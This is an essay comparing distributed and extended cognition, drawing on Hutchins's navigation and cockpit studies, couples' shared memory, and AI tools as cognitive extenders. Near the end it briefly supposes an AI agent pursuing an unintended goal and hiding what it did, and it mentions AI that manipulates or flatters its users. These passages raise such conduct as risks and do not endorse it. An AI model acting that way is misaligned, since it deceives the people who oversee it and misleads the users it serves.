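Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, concludes that the organisation discovered the shortcut before any of its members did. He observes that common sense credits any new way of working either to outside designers or to the workers' own conscious reflection. Here the two men mostly dealt with whatever was going wrong at the time, such as a forgotten number or a colleague waiting for an answer, and they were using the shortcut regularly before they had a word for it. According to Hutchins, the calculator helped by changing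 how each of them related to the task, since one now had to tell the other what to add. It did not make them faster or more accurate. The compass heading went to the plotter and the relative bearings to the recorder, which probably made it convenient to finish one group of numbers before starting on the other.

That last phrase claims more than the episode supports. People who cut across a lawn also make an efficient path that nobody planned, and we do not say that the crowd discovered it. But the episode is good evidence that a group's method can improve without anyone understanding the improvement. If an investigator had asked the two men afterwards why they had reorganised the work, they might have given a sensible reason that played no part in what happened.

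### Memory in a cockpit

The navigation team computes something new every three minutes. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* instead examines how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner, stores information and uses it later. The aircraft's wings suit fast flight, so as it slows down to land, the crew must enlarge them by extending slats at the front and flaps at the back. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. If the crew extends the flaps too late, the wing may stall. If it extends them too early, the rush of air puts a heavy load on them.

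About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and finds the card for that weight in a booklet. For 122,000 pounds, the card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps in, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The same pilot props up the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the other pilot repeats them. Each then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of an airspeed dial.

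During the descent, the needle on the dial falls towards a marker. The pilot flying calls out the next setting and the other pilot moves the handle. They only have to see that the needle is close to the marker and know what that marker means, so neither has to recall the number 177 or compare it with the current speed.

Hutchins calls this process the cockpit's memory because the crew create information, save it and later use it to organise what they do. The parts of this memory last for different lengths of time. The booklet stays the same for the life of the aircraft, the markers hold their values for one approach, and spoken words vanish at once. The pilots may also remember the speeds themselves, but nobody knows how well or for how long. Like the shopper's written list, the markers let people do the job with a different skill, in this case judging distance by eye, without improving their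 own memories.

This memory also fails differently from a pilot's own. A pilot recalling speeds one by one might get one wrong, but opening the booklet at the wrong card gives a complete set of wrong speeds that look consistent. The card shows the weight it applies to and usually stands a few inches below the weight display, which helps the crew catch this mistake. They can also compare the two dials.

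In the study, an orange marker on the airspeed dial shows the target speed. On the final approach, one pilot must call out whenever the speed is more than five knots from the target. The base of the marker covers about ten knots on the dial, so the pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of it instead of doing the subtraction. An engineer told Hutchins that the specification for a similar instrument on Boeing aircraft did not give the width of the base. A designer who narrowed the marker to tidy up the dial would remove a method of calculation without knowing that it existed.

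Hutchins observed crews on more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, but his account is stylised and based on an airline's manual. His paper therefore explains how the procedure works when people follow it, but explains little about how speeds get forgotten. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* accepts that studying the crew and instruments together improved on studying pilots separately, but argues that Hutchins's account still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system.

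### When communication makes a group worse

The navigators mostly pass readings along a chain. People also tell each other what they think is going on, and *Cognition in the Wild* uses a computer simulation to explore how this affects a group.

Each member of the simulated group is a small network of linked units. Each unit stands for a hypothesis, and its activation shows how strongly the network accepts that hypothesis. Hypotheses that fit together strengthen one another, and those that conflict weaken one another. For an officer who sees another ship's lights at night, "The ship is coming towards us" fits with "We are looking at its bow" and conflicts with "It is moving away". The network soon settles on one coherent interpretation, and the accepted hypotheses then weaken the hypotheses that conflict with them. This gives the network a confirmation bias, a tendency to stick to an interpretation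 and discount evidence against it.

Three parameters describe each network:

- its constraint structure, meaning which hypotheses support or oppose which
- its access to evidence from the environment
- its initial pattern of activation, or which way it leans at the start

Four more describe communication:

- which networks communicate with which
- which hypotheses they communicate about
- how persuasive they are, meaning how strongly one network's activation pushes another's
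- when they communicate

Without communication, the three individual parameters determine which interpretation each network reaches, so a group whose members differ in any of them will probably produce several interpretations. *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), a blog post that reprints passages from the book, includes Hutchins's description of the same group starting again with more persuasive members. The networks move faster and in groups, some to one interpretation and some to another, and then respond only a little to further evidence.

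A simplified example shows why. Suppose a network favours the interpretation that the ship is moving away, and its other hypotheses support this with a strength of 2. Evidence against it then arrives with a strength of 3. Alone, the network has a balance of −1 and drops the interpretation. If it is connected to four other networks that favour the same interpretation, each adding 0.5 of support, the balance is +1 and it keeps the interpretation. The same is true of all five networks, so the group keeps an interpretation that each network would have dropped alone.

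The timing of communication matters for the same reason. If the five networks receive the evidence before they communicate, the evidence shifts each one from the mistaken view to the better one, and communication then reinforces the better view. If they communicate first, their shared initial leaning becomes too strong for the evidence to change. Judges take a similar precaution when they tell jurors not to discuss a case before hearing all the evidence.

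The simulation shows that a group can be more biased than its members, but not how often this happens in real groups. Hutchins asks whether people ever communicate richly enough for it to happen and answers "Perhaps". In the only experiment in the reprinted passages, Robert Buckhout in 1982 asked groups of witnesses to agree on a description of a suspect. The groups gave more complete descriptions than individuals did, but also included more wrong details. This is a drawback of pooling memories, but it isn't clear that the groups ignored contrary evidence.

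Later models are a reason to be cautious about the general lesson. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that simulated scientists were more likely to settle on the better of two options when fewer of them were in contact. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that such results do not hold up across changes in the models' parameters. These simulated scientists share their data, whereas Hutchins's networks push one another towards conclusions. The danger is therefore greatest when people exchange opinions without the evidence behind them, and avoiding it does not require stopping people from sharing what they have observed.

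### Does the ship think?

Everyone can agree on what the crew did and still disagree about whether the ship or its team thinks. Blomberg separates four claims that readers of Hutchins tend to run together:

- Cognitive scientists need to watch people in everyday settings to find out what minds are for.
- An organised group with its tools is a computational system, and cognitive science should study it as one.
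- A person's thinking can include things outside the body.
- Such a group can itself be an agent that perceives, remembers and reasons.

Most of the controversy is about the claim that the team is an agent. Hutchins says that the navigation team perceives, remembers, detects errors, reflects on itself and has confirmation bias, and he insists that these are not metaphors. The best argument for this is that cognitive scientists used to describe the mind as something that manipulates symbols by rules, which nobody has seen happen in a head but anyone can watch happen on the bridge. The description therefore fits the team literally and the individual only by analogy. This argument shows that the team computes, but a spreadsheet also computes, so Adams and Aizawa regard distributed cognition as a theory of naturally occurring computation rather than of cognition.

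Blomberg asks whether extended cognition could fill the gap, since thinking that can include a notebook might also include a ship's whole bridge. But Blomberg finds that Hutchins's own test, which puts boundaries where little information crosses, divides the team. A bearing taker looking through the alidade continuously exchanges a lot of information with it but sends the recorder only a few digits by telephone, so each sailor with an instrument looks like a separate system. Blomberg concludes that anyone who wants to study the whole team as part of the science of human cognition probably has to defend the claim that the team is an agent, but doesn't decide whether it is one. People who use distributed cognition to design better workplaces don't need that claim.

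The case that the team is an agent would be stronger if the team represented something that no member does. The critic Cosma Shalizi looked for an example and found none. His *Naval Collective Intelligence* argues that the chart shows the ship's position to the quartermaster in charge, and is not a representation inside a mind belonging to the ship. A brain is different, because we can't assign a person's idea to any particular neuron. Shalizi also argues that everything Hutchins observed is compatible with orthodox cognitive science, which can treat a team as another environment for individual thinkers.

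Blomberg tentatively suggests that a group might count as an agent if it computes with representations that none of its members has. The gyrocompass episode looks like the best candidate, since the team was using a method that nobody had thought of. But somebody understood each number the team worked with, including the intermediate sum. Nobody had the pattern in the work in mind, but such a pattern need not represent anything.

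The philosopher Ronald Giere offers a way to accept the research without accepting a group mind. As Blomberg reports it, Giere counts a team as a cognitive system simply because it produces knowledge, but holds that only people know things. The plotter and perhaps one or two others know where the ship is, but the chart and the team do not. Giere's strongest reason is that "cognition" is a specialists' word, which scientists may define as broadly as they find useful, while "believe" and "remember" are everyday words. We normally apply those words to someone who can be surprised, change their mind or take responsibility, and nothing in the navigation study requires us to apply them to a ship.

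Defenders of group cognition think this gives up too much. In *Recognizing Group Cognition* (2010), Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone argued that groups have cognitive abilities of their own when those abilities depend on how the members are organised. They use a test from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which a property of a whole is a mere sum if rearranging the parts does not change it, as with the weight of a pile of bricks. The *Palau*'s team passes the test because the same two men performed differently once they added the numbers in a different order. Hutchins's simulation also passes, because the same networks became more biased when only their persuasiveness changed. This is a strong reason to study groups as well as individuals. But a traffic jam also depends on how its cars are arranged, so the test shows that organisation matters, but not whether the result is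 thinking.

Bryce Huebner argues in *Macrocognition* (2014) that the idea of a group mind is not absurd on its face, because an individual's mind also depends on the coordination of limited parts. The brain's many specialised parts together produce beliefs and plans, though none of them understands what the person is doing. Huebner also sets strict limits. For example, we should not credit a group with mental states if it is only carrying out the intentions of a few powerful people who set it up. This rule seems to exclude the ordinary fix cycle, since the Navy designed it and officers supervise it. The reorganisation after the gyrocompass failed is a better candidate for group mental states, but it involved mainly two people for a short time.

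Giere's view fits the evidence from the *Palau* best. It allows every explanation that Hutchins gives, including how the ship's position is computed and why the shortcut appeared, without attributing to the ship a belief that the plotter already has. Another kind of group, such as a corporation that keeps pursuing a policy none of its managers supports, might give Theiner and Huebner a stronger case.

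### What an untestable perspective costs

In the introduction to *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins said that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing their members, a claim that could be false. Blomberg notes that the book sometimes treats distributed cognition as a theory of certain systems, whereas later writings treat it as a way of looking at all cognition. By 2013 Hutchins was saying that to adopt the perspective is "not to make any claim about the nature of the world", so no experiment could test it.

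If every process can be seen as distributed, the ship and the cockpit are not evidence for the perspective, because no ship or cockpit could have counted against it. For the same reason, Shalizi's description of the same crew as individuals in an unusual environment does not contradict it. The perspective also cannot support the claim that the ship thinks, since that would be a claim about the world. And it leaves the investigator to decide what to study. After an accident, one analyst may look at a sailor, another at the bridge and a third at the Navy, and all three will find a distributed process. The flow of information does not settle the choice either, since on the *Palau* it does not pick out the team as the unit to study.

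Researchers can test only the particular hypotheses they form with the help of distributed cognition, and Hutchins offers several. One is that intelligent systems at every scale, from brains to societies, consist of densely connected regions with sparser connections between them. Another is that cultural practices make experience more predictable, as when a crowd forms a queue. Researchers could test either hypothesis and find it false. They could also test the simulation's lesson by giving the same evidence to teams that talk immediately and teams that wait before talking. If waiting made no difference, that would count against the simulation as a model of human groups, but not against distributed cognition.

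## Where the two notions differ

Suppose someone multiplies 47 by 36 once on paper and once in their head. On the extended view, only the calculation on paper can include anything outside the person. Distributed cognition applies to both. The calculation on paper involves a hand, a pencil and rows of figures. The one in the head involves many areas of the brain and the multiplication tables that somebody taught the person.

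Hutchins therefore describes extended cognition as one kind of cognition, and distributed cognition as a perspective on all of it. It makes sense to ask whether a particular piece of thinking is extended, since the answer could be no. He sees little point in asking whether it is distributed, and asks instead what the parts are and how they interact. The main differences are these:

| | Extended cognition | Distributed cognition |
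|---|---|---|
| What it is | A claim that some thinking includes things outside the body | A way of studying any thinking |
| Centre | A person, or the person's brain | Whatever the study finds: one centre, several or none |
| Boundary | The skin or skull, which thinking sometimes crosses | Wherever little information passes |
| Usual size | One person and nearby things or people | Anything from a brain to a society |
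| Usual duration | Seconds or minutes | Anything from a moment to generations |
| Who holds the resulting belief | The person at the centre | Usually one or more members; the group only if it is an agent |
| Who answers for an error | Normally the person at the centre | Left open; the study shows how the error arose |

### Centre, boundary and scale

The notion of extended cognition requires a centre, because there must be something to extend. Otto's notebook extends his memory, not the other way around. The notion also requires a boundary, because thinking counts as extended only when it crosses the skin or skull.

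In distributed cognition, researchers have to discover both. Hutchins and his team recorded the eye movements of two airline pilots in a Boeing 787 simulator as they entered a route into the flight computer. While the first officer traced the next leg on a chart and read it out, the captain looked at the blank space on the display where the next waypoint would go. The first officer then looked at the same space and prepared to type. If we centred our account on the first officer, we would treat the chart as his tool and the captain as part of his surroundings, and we would miss the coordination between the two pilots. Hutchins thinks this coordination affects how likely they are to notice an alert or catch an error.

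Even when only one person is involved, the two sides disagree about what makes that person the centre of the cognitive system. Clark argues that the brain recruits whatever mix of resources will solve a problem with the least effort. Hutchins objects that people invent few of the methods they use. Otto, for example, did not invent writing, page numbers or street numbers. A chimpanzee that learns number symbols from its keepers is an even clearer case. It has to learn something, but the activity exists only between it and the keepers, so it would be strange to credit the chimpanzee with organising it.

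This is a good argument about where methods come from, but it doesn't show that the person stops being the centre while using them. A chess player may have learned every opening from books and still be the one who chooses the move. Clark also accepts that groups of people built up many of these resources over long periods. He and Hutchins still disagree about how much of the organising a brain does on a given occasion, which Hutchins regards as a question for research.

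The two notions also differ in scale. Extended cognition usually concerns something slightly larger than a person, such as Otto with his notebook. Distributed cognition is not tied to systems of any particular size. Hutchins considers the emergence of a shared language a cognitive achievement, although no individual achieves it. In the 1990s, he and his colleague Hazlehurst built computer models of communities that had to agree on a set of words without a teacher. A few years earlier, the computer scientists Hinton and Becker had asked how separate visual areas of a brain could learn, also without a teacher, to exchange the information needed to judge depth. The programs were quite different, but both gradually increased mutual information, which measures how much one signal reveals about another.

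That coincidence is some of the best evidence that the perspective is useful, because someone who studied only brains or only communities could easily have missed it. But it is a coincidence between two models, and real languages and brains may work differently.

Distributed cognition also covers cases in which nothing is extended. The stars of the Big Dipper are just points of light, and people see a dipper in them by using a way of looking they learned from others. Hutchins does not consider this a good example of extended cognition, presumably because the stars do not respond to anything the viewer does.

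### What "distributed" means

Hutchins places extended cognition inside distributed cognition, as a hypothesis that researchers can test from that perspective. Others use the words differently. Wheeler, in *Distributed Cognition in the Analytic and Continental Traditions*, calls thinking distributed when it is spread in some way over the brain, the rest of the body and, in many cases, tools, texts, other people and institutions. Wheeler explains this through the narrower ideas that cognition is embodied (it depends on having a particular kind of body), embedded, extended or enactive (it consists in actively engaging with the world). This makes "distributed" an umbrella term, which is convenient for a survey but puts extended cognition and its main rival, embedded cognition, under one heading.

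Michaelian and Sutton (2013), in *Distributed Cognition and Memory Research*, treat distributed and extended cognition together, as hypotheses that remembering often, but not always, involves more than the brain. Hutchins would apply "not always" only to extended cognition. Blomberg complains that philosophers often use "distributed cognition" as little more than a synonym for the extended mind. Rupert keeps the two apart by setting aside any thinker composed of more than one mind. Rupert's evidence about interference and the generation effect therefore concerns individuals with tools, and leaves open what to say about crews and couples.

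From here on, "distributed cognition" keeps Hutchins's meaning, even where a writer under discussion uses the term differently.

### Who holds the belief and who answers for the error

When scientists work together, it is not always obvious who knows the result. Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, starts from the theory that someone knows something when their own cognitive skill explains a significant part of why they got it right. On this theory, if a brain lesion happened to give someone reliable beliefs, those beliefs would not be knowledge.

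An astronomer who has recently learned to use the Hubble Space Telescope gains knowledge with the help of an instrument. After long practice, she may use it as fluently as her eyes and talk of "seeing" the cosmos through it. Pritchard would then count the telescope as part of the process by which she finds things out. The knowledge is hers in both cases. The same applies when the help comes from another person. A researcher who accepts a colleague's calibration readings as an expert report knows the result, and so does one who has worked with the colleague for so long that the colleague's work has become part of the researcher's own thinking.

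Pritchard reserves the word "distributed" for a stronger possibility, in which knowledge belongs to the group and not to its members. The most likely examples are the very large teams in high-energy physics described by the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina. Nobody has overall responsibility in these teams, and a network of meetings keeps the work going. Even in these teams, Pritchard thinks we can probably credit the knowledge to individuals who depend heavily on one another. His view resembles Giere's view of the ship's crew, and it is compatible with studying the whole laboratory as a distributed system in Hutchins's sense.

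The philosopher Wray points out that when one member of a close-knit team fabricates data, the others insist that person alone is to blame. Wray concludes that responsibility belongs to individuals even in such a team, and doubts that one researcher can be part of another's thinking. Pritchard replies that the fabricator contributed nothing to the team's successes, and so was never part of the process that produced them.

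This reply conflicts with Clark and Chalmers's treatment of Twin Otto, whose notebook entry counts as part of what he believes even though it is wrong. A better reply is that the dishonest colleague may have been part of the other researchers' thinking but is still the one to blame, because a colleague, unlike a notebook, can choose not to lie.

If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, a wrong entry is a kind of misremembering, and he is responsible for it, just as people are responsible for forgetting an appointment. Researchers studying distributed cognition would ask how the wrong address got into the notebook and why nobody caught it. The answers may prevent the next mistake, but they do not settle who should apologise or pay.

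Umar (2026), in *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, draws a similar distinction for students who write with AI. Distributed cognition can describe how the student and the system divided the work. Intellectual ownership depends on whether the student understands the work's reasoning, can tell their own contribution from the system's and can defend the conclusion. A student who wrote very little may meet these conditions, and one who rewrote most of the sentences but left the system's argument intact may not. Umar presents this as a theory that still needs testing with advanced children and adolescents.

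### Couples who remember for each other

In many long marriages, one partner remembers the birthdays, the other remembers where the documents are, and each knows what to ask the other. Psychologists call this transactive memory, a term from Daniel Wegner and colleagues. Their descriptions of it fit both notions. *Transactive memory systems scale for couples* presents it as people using each other's memories as extensions of their own. *Ageing Together* presents the theory as treating the couple as a single unit of analysis.

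Barnier, Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples*, tested 39 couples who had been married for 49 years on average. The partners did three memory tasks separately, and a week later did them together. The researchers compared each couple's joint score with a pooled score, which counts everything that either partner had recalled alone and counts duplicates once. Strangers who try to remember things together usually do worse than their pooled score. The couples' average scores were:

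| Task | Pooled score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, first attempt | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Word list, fourth attempt | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Countries in Europe | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| Names of mutual friends | 30.9 | 47.6 |

Two years later, 32 of the couples did the tasks together again. They still beat their original pooled scores on countries and friends, and the couples who had gained most the first time tended to gain most again. The gains were not clearly related to how intimate the partners felt. On the friends task, couples gained more if they used strategies such as starting with one partner's workmates and then moving on to the other's. The couples had answered the same questions about countries and friends a week earlier, whereas the word list was new, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though probably not all 17 extra friends.

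The result for friends is hard to explain if partners serve only as notebooks for each other, because looking things up in each other's memory could at best make the joint score equal the pooled score. The extra names seem to have come from the exchange between them, as when a remark by one reminds the other of someone. A researcher has to study the couple as a unit to understand that exchange. A researcher interested in extended cognition would look at one partner, and ask whether he accepts his wife's memories without checking them and how he manages when she is away.

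However, the couple does not need to be a separate knower. Pritchard classifies transactive memory as extended knowledge that belongs to individuals. That seems right for the friends task, since both partners know a name once either has said it.

### People as parts of other people, and of machines

If a wife's memory is part of her husband's mind, then his is presumably part of hers, and each mind contains part of the other. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (Smart, 2017) describes a related possibility called conjoined minds. Two people look up the Museum of Modern Art on their phones and reach the same online entry. If the entry counts as part of what each of them believes, their minds overlap. This is no more contradictory than two houses sharing a wall. But if the entry has the wrong address, both people will give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is no evidence that the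 address is right.

Strangers can also extend a person's cognition. VizWiz lets blind people photograph something with a phone and quickly receive descriptions of it from other people. Smart compares its users with Otto, since both make up for a disability by using something outside the body. But Otto wrote his own notebook entries and once accepted them, while a VizWiz user depends on whoever happens to answer. Blomberg observes that socially extended cognition of this kind still has one person at its centre, which the groups Hutchins studies often lack.

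Smart also reverses the usual arrangement with human-extended machine cognition, in which the machine is the centre and people are its extensions. For example, a program that translates documents might send each sentence it can't handle to whichever freelance translator is available. The translators never see the whole document. The program determines when to consult them and how to use their answers, much as Otto does with his notebook.

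In some cases people only help the machine. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* (Smart, 2017) gives two examples. Amazon's recommendations depend on what other customers have bought, and Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by the links that people have made to them. These people shape the information the machine uses, but Smart does not count them as parts of the process that produces a recommendation or a ranking. This is the distinction between embedded and extended cognition, applied to a machine instead of a person.

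If human-extended machine cognition is possible, extended cognition needs a centre, but that centre doesn't have to be alive. Clark's view that the centre is an organism would then describe the usual case rather than a requirement. Philosophers may still dispute whether a translation program has any cognition to extend.

An investigator using the distributed perspective can leave that dispute aside and trace the messages. If they all pass through the program, the program is the centre. But the investigator might find that the translators had set up a group chat where they settled difficult terms among themselves. The work would then have two centres, one of which the program's designers knew nothing about.

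### Three analysts and one AI tool

The choice between the two notions can affect what someone measures. Suppose three analysts judge whether a payment is fraudulent and the majority decides. Each is wrong in 15 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, meaning that one analyst's mistake makes a colleague's mistake no more likely. The majority is wrong when exactly two analysts are wrong or when all three are:

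3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.0574 + 0.0034 = 0.0608

The group is therefore wrong in about 6.1 per cent of cases. Now all three analysts start using the same AI tool. Each becomes more accurate and is wrong in only 10 per cent of cases, but they are all wrong in the same ones. The majority is therefore also wrong in 10 per cent of cases, so the group is less accurate than before.

This happens because the vote no longer corrects mistakes. Without the tool, exactly one of the three analysts is wrong in about 325 of every 1,000 cases, and the other two outvote that analyst. With the tool, whenever one analyst is wrong, at least one other is too, so the majority is wrong.

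Real analysts would probably share some errors and not others. Suppose that in a proportion *c* of cases all three adopt the tool's answer, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases they judge independently, and each is again wrong 10 per cent of the time. Three independent analysts with that error rate produce a wrong majority in 2.8 per cent of cases, so the group's error rate is:

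*c* × 10% + (1 − *c*) × 2.8%

| Cases in which all three adopt the tool's answer (*c*) | Chance that a particular colleague is also wrong when one analyst is wrong | Group's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 33% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 6.4% |
| 75% | 78% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

In every row, each analyst is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. The group does better with the tool than without it until *c* reaches about 45 per cent, at which point any two analysts share roughly half their errors.

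The comparison also depends on how independent the analysts' judgements were before they used the tool. People with the same training often make the same mistakes. If the unaided analysts already shared a single judgement in 44 per cent of cases, their majority would have been wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and even a completely shared tool would not have raised that rate.

An observer applying extended cognition would study each analyst together with the tool, checking whether the analyst accepts its answers automatically and comparing the analyst's accuracy with and without it. The observer would find that the tool cuts each of the three analysts' error rates from 15 to 10 per cent, and so might well recommend it. An observer applying distributed cognition would study the group, recording how often the analysts are wrong in the same cases, whether they see the tool's answer before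 forming their own view, and how often the vote corrects a mistake made by only one analyst.

An observer who starts from extended cognition could still notice the problem. If the tool is part of each analyst's thinking, the analysts have conjoined minds in Smart's sense, and their three votes are not independent. But the observer has to compare the analysts with one another to see this, and a claim about where one person's mind ends gives no particular reason to do so. A statistician who audited the group's decisions would find the problem without using either notion.

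Looking at the group also suggests giving the tool to only one analyst, a remedy that testing the analysts one by one would not suggest. If the tool's errors are independent of the other two analysts' errors, the group is wrong in 4.8 per cent of cases. That is a lower error rate than with no tool, and less than half the rate when all three use the tool and share every error.

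## Relying on AI as part of one's own thinking

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler describes LLM-Otto, a version of Otto who replaces his notebook with a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM) and keeps a record of their conversations. When he asks for his favourite places in New York, it lists the ones he has mentioned. Osler counts this as highly integrated remembering because the chatbot is easy to reach and personal to Otto, he trusts it, and it lets him remember what he could not alone. Clark and Chalmers's four conditions give a more mixed result.

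### A language model and the four conditions

The chatbot is reliably available only as long as the company that runs it doesn't change it. Osler borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Clowes, in which Otto keeps a list of his favourite places in an app. One day the free version of the app shows the ten most popular places in the city instead of his list. Although Otto still has the app, he has lost access to his list without noticing, and he keeps visiting what he takes to be his favourites.

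Otto can easily consult the chatbot because he asks in ordinary words and doesn't have to find the right page. Unlike a notebook entry, the chatbot's answer may depend on how he phrases the question.

He can choose whether to endorse the answers automatically, but he has less reason to do so than with a notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2024 finding that language models prompted to rate their confidence mostly gave figures between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not their answers were right. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a wrong answer can still read as fluently as a correct one.

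Only some of the chatbot's output meets the condition of past endorsement. Otto once accepted the places he mentioned himself, but not anything the chatbot newly generates, and both appear in the same list. In Osler's example, the list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that does not exist, and Otto searches Manhattan for a museum he seems to remember.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the conditions assume a passive tool. Effortless use is a good sign that a notebook responds only to its owner, but a smart tennis racket that corrects the player's swing may feel just as effortless while contributing some of the movement. In another of their examples, a speaker pauses for a word to criticize a philosopher's writing, a colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to express their own opinion.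 A language model can offer words like this continually. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the result "midtended" cognition, between what a person intends and what a tool adds.

### Consulted or extended?

The verdict of *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a well-used language model is consulted, not extended, rests on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A tool is part of someone's mind only if they accept what it delivers without checking it.
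2. Language models make mistakes that a user cannot recognise from the wording.
3. So people who use a model well check its answers.
4. So the model is not part of their minds.

This has an odd consequence. The only people whose minds could extend into a language model are those who use it badly.

A defender of extended cognition can reply that people check their own memories too. Someone who remembers locking the front door may go back and try the handle before a long holiday. On this view, the memory is still part of their mind as long as they normally rely on it. A writer might likewise rely on a model for spelling but look up every legal citation it gives. The model would then be part of the writer's mind for spelling and an outside source for law.

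One can also reject the first premise. Clark and Chalmers introduced automatic endorsement to explain when a notebook entry counts as something Otto believes. They did not require it for multiplication on paper, where the figures are part of the calculation even when a careful person checks them. Similarly, a model could be part of how someone works out an argument even if they throw away half of what it produces. This reply seems right, and it narrows the argument's conclusion to the claim that careful users do not already believe whatever the model would tell them. But a colleague can help work out an argument in the same way, and few people would call the colleague part of their mind.

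### AI extenders

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* drops the requirement of automatic endorsement and uses the term "AI extender", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders* (2019). An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI. They define a cognitive extender as something external that is coupled to a person and improves their thinking, and whose loss leaves them thinking no better than before they had it, and possibly worse.

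Suppose a translator scores 60 out of 100 unaided and 80 with an AI system. If the system fails and the translator scores 60 again, the whole benefit is lost. If the translator scores 50, they are doing worse than before they used the system, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call atrophy.

The definition doesn't show that the system is part of the translator's mind. A reading lamp also helps people think, and the whole benefit disappears when the bulb fails, but the lamp isn't part of their minds. Hernández-Orallo and Vold adopt the extended view without arguing for it at length, so a defender of embedded cognition can accept most of what they say about the risks.

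They place AI extenders between the two ends of a continuum. At one end, a person gives a system a whole novel and the system does all the translating. At the other end, a person studies the system's translations and learns its methods until they no longer need it. With an extender, the person and the system go through the text together. The system handles the easy sentences, while the person takes the hard ones and learns where the system tends to fail. Someone who knows only a little of both languages may then produce a better translation than they or the system could alone.

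Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider a system's lack of autonomy crucial to its being an extender. By this standard, the same language model can be an extender when a programmer works through a bug with it, but not when the programmer leaves it to write a program by itself. As AI agents take on longer tasks, more of their work falls outside this category.

They sort the risks into five groups:

- Atrophy and safety. The unsafe thing may be the person without the tool, if it fails suddenly.
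- Moral status and personal identity. Nobody should interfere with an extended mind without permission, or remove part of it because its owner can no longer pay.
- Responsibility and trust. A manufacturer can use the software licence to put the blame on the user. Where the law forbids an autonomous system, a company could have a person use the same system and take responsibility for it.
- Interference and control. An extender that learns how its user thinks, in order to help, can also watch and manipulate the user.
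- Education and assessment. Examiners and employers must decide whether to test people with their extenders or without them.

In a 2016 essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, drew a related distinction between complementary artefacts, such as the abacus, and competitive ones, such as the calculator. Expert abacus users can eventually do sums with an imagined abacus, whereas using a calculator doesn't make people any better at arithmetic without it. (The calculator would still be a complement in Sutton and Menary's sense.) Krakauer fears apps that take over people's judgement more than he fears a machine with a mind of its own. He compares the apps' users to the lotus-eaters in the *Odyssey*, who ate a fruit so delicious that they no longer wanted to go home.

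In a reply for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, John Danaher points out that a notepad fits neither class, because its user never learns to do without it but still does the thinking. Danaher also discusses the broader objection that new tools change which mental tasks are worth doing. Socrates feared that writing would ruin people's memories, but few people now regret its invention. Danaher doubts that this history should reassure us, because if AI becomes better than people at every mental task, people may have no worthwhile task to move to.

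The same AI can also fall into either of Krakauer's classes, depending on how people use it. Scientific American reports on a study which found that the quality of Go players' decisions stayed about the same for 66 years, then began to rise after programs beat the human champions in 2016 and 2017. Tournament players have to choose their moves unaided, so the programs could help only as far as players learned from them.

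### Aligning the person and the AI together

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark responds to fears about generative AI by arguing that humans naturally build "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and other resources, and that what matters is how people fit AI into their thinking. According to a podcast summary of the same name, Clark recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of skills for reasoning with AI.

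Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, reports Clark's more specific advice that people should think about a subject before they turn to AI, and should treat the AI as a colleague who has some great ideas but is sometimes "entirely off the rails". Clark allows some laziness when collecting public information, though people should still double-check the result. He also worries that offloading leads to more offloading, and that a power cut or cyberattack could suddenly take these services away.

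This is sensible advice, but it conflicts with the condition of automatic endorsement, since nobody accepts everything such a colleague says. Clark can avoid the conflict by treating AI as part of people's reasoning, like figures on paper, rather than as a store of their beliefs.

Clark's advice is mainly for users, but in *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) want designers to align the person and the AI as one unit. They argue that the usual problem of controlling AI assumes a separate agent, and that this assumption weakens as AI shapes what people notice, which options they consider and how they see themselves. They propose "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI limit each other. The person sets goals and makes value judgements, while the AI finds patterns and combines information. The system would have to justify its answers, signal uncertainty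 and draw on varied sources. Otherwise, they warn, people may hand over to the AI the authority to decide what is true.

One proposed measure of how closely a person and an AI are coupled is the mutual information between their decisions. It would be equally high whether the AI had learned to predict the person or the person simply copied the AI, so it can't distinguish healthy co-regulation from surrender to the AI.

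A more serious problem is that they offer co-regulation instead of external control. Co-regulation might help with an assistant that flatters its user. But an AI agent might pursue an unintended goal overnight and hide what it did, and the user's good habits of thought would not stop it.

### Evidence that people lose skills

In their 2026 review *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues distinguish learned skills, such as arithmetic, from basic abilities, such as selective attention. Research on cognitive training has generally found that people get better at the task they practise and not much else, which suggests that basic abilities are hard to strengthen or weaken. Skills depend on practice, so people who use AI instead of practising are likely to learn less and forget more of what they have already learned.

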